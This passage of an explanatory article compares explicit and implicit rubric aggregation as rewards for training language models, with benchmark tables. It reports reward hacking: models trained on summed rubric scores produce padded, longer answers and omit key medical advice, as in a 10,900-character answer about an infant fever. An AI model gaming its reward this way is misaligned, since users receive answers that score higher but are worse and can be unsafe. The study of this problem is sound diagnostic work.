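| HealthBench (1,000 cases) | o3-mini | 25.6% | 31.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | o3-mini | 33.3% | 38.6% |

Implicit aggregation did better than explicit aggregation in all four comparisons. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that a judge can balance the criteria for each prompt better than fixed, hand-made weights can. But in a separate experiment, removing the weights from the rubrics in the implicit version hardly changed the HealthBench score (37.6 percent without them and 37.2 with them), which casts some doubt on that explanation. The implicit and explicit versions also differ in whether the judge sees the criteria together and whether it can give partial credit.

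The science results are less reliable than the medical ones because scores on GPQA varied by several points between runs. Gunjal and colleagues first reported a gain of up to 13 percent over rubric-free ratings on GPQA, but the version published in 2026 lowered this to 7 percent. The gain on HealthBench rose from 28 to 31 percent.

### Longer answers, higher scores

In 2026, the developers of a 31-billion-parameter medical model tried both kinds of reward during one stage of its training. After 200 training steps, which method did better depended on whether the benchmark score included a length penalty.

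| Benchmark | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.19 | 50.50 |
| HealthBench Hard, length-adjusted | 3.82 | 31.94 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.30 | 64.07 |
| HealthBench Professional, length-adjusted | 44.57 | 53.45 |

With explicit aggregation, answers grew to about twice the length of those from implicit aggregation and met more of the positive criteria in the training rubrics (89.6 percent compared with 72.9 percent).

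The developers suggest that a sum rises with each extra criterion an answer meets, whereas a judge's overall rating stops rising once the answer seems good enough. For example, with 20 equally weighted criteria, meeting 17 instead of 16 raises the sum from 0.80 to 0.85. A judge rating the same two answers from 1 to 10 might give both an 8, so the model would get no extra reward for adding another paragraph.

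The length penalty is severe, taking 52 points from one model and 19 from the other on HealthBench Hard, but a much milder one would also reverse the result. The two methods would tie with only 17 percent of the penalty on HealthBench Hard and about 32 percent on HealthBench Professional. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how much a reader's time is worth, which the rubrics didn't specify.

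### Length is not the whole problem

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the explanation by changing only the reward. It trained Qwen3 4B on medical rubrics and scored the results on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, which uses criteria written for each case. Appropriateness uses criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, not a doctor, did the scoring.

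| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, judged in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall rating from the same criteria | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the sum of the rubric scores raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. Neither making answers 42 percent shorter nor changing the weights helped much. Using an overall rating instead recovered almost 40 percent of the lost appropriateness, but the model still ended well below where it started.

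The study found the incentive before training the model, by editing its answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the summed reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless rewording changed it by about 1 point. So a model could omit the key advice, name one more item and still receive a much higher reward.

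### The case for a better explicit rule

These results are evidence against a plain sum more than against explicit aggregation, because code can combine scores in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. Otherwise, the reward is the weighted sum. An answer with a sum of 0.85 would get zero if it scored below 0.5 on one essential criterion.

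Another alternative, from *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), uses exam statistics to infer an answer's underlying quality from the pattern of verdicts instead of adding up assigned points. This reward raised the average criterion score by 1.7 points over GRPO, a standard training method, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on hard criteria in medicine and science. An explicit reward can therefore be improved, but the criterion score doesn't measure whether the answers also became padded.

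The rubric may be at fault too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, recommending a needless high-risk test carried no penalty because the rubric had no criterion against it. The study's own method rewrites the criteria into two to five groups, each with a condition that fails the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Under this method, the needless test was penalized. After training with this method, appropriateness was 36.8 and coverage 35.0, about the same as with one overall rating.

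But that method is only partly explicit. The judge gives one verdict on each group of criteria, and code then adds up the verdicts. The version that grouped the original criteria word for word was scored the same way. Neither shows what would happen if the judge scored every criterion separately and code required all of them to pass. Giving partial credit within groups also worked about as well as all-or-nothing verdicts, so the all-or-nothing rule may not be what helped. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns points by itself.

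An overall rating doesn't always solve the problem either. In science, where many criteria require a derivation, training on the plain sum lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. An overall rating recovered at most 3.2 of those points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5. But in creative and other writing, training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, and the study doesn't establish why.

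A recorded rule does make problems easier to diagnose and fix. Fan and colleagues could measure the unequal gains they found because every criterion had its own score. With only an overall rating, a developer can see that long answers get higher ratings but not which criteria they satisfy. Stored criterion scores also let the developer test a corrected rule before training again.

Stricter rules also have a drawback. Fan and colleagues point out that turning each score into a pass or fail and counting the passes produces many ties. If all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* merged all its groups into a single pass/fail verdict, all the answers got the same reward for about two thirds of the prompts.

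### Choosing a method

Explicit aggregation is better when people have already agreed on how to combine the scores and the judge scores the criteria reliably. This is often true of exams, safety requirements and contracts, where someone may have to justify a rejection. The case for it is weaker when a model wrote both the criteria and the weights, because the total then looks more precise than the rubric is.

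One overall judgment makes more sense when the criteria are only examples of what to look for, or when quality depends on how the parts work together. It also suits quick comparisons of many systems, as in the search study, as long as nobody relies on the individual labels. A developer should first check the judge against human ratings on the same kind of task, since the better method differed between GPT-4o and Llama even with the same rubric.

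A plain sum over a long checklist is the riskiest option for training, especially if an answer can meet criteria just by mentioning things. An overall rating or a few grouped verdicts is a safer starting point, and the developer can still record separate criterion scores for diagnosis without using them as the reward. With either approach, the developer should keep some criteria out of training and report answer length in the evaluation, because the score that training optimizes can rise while the answers get worse.
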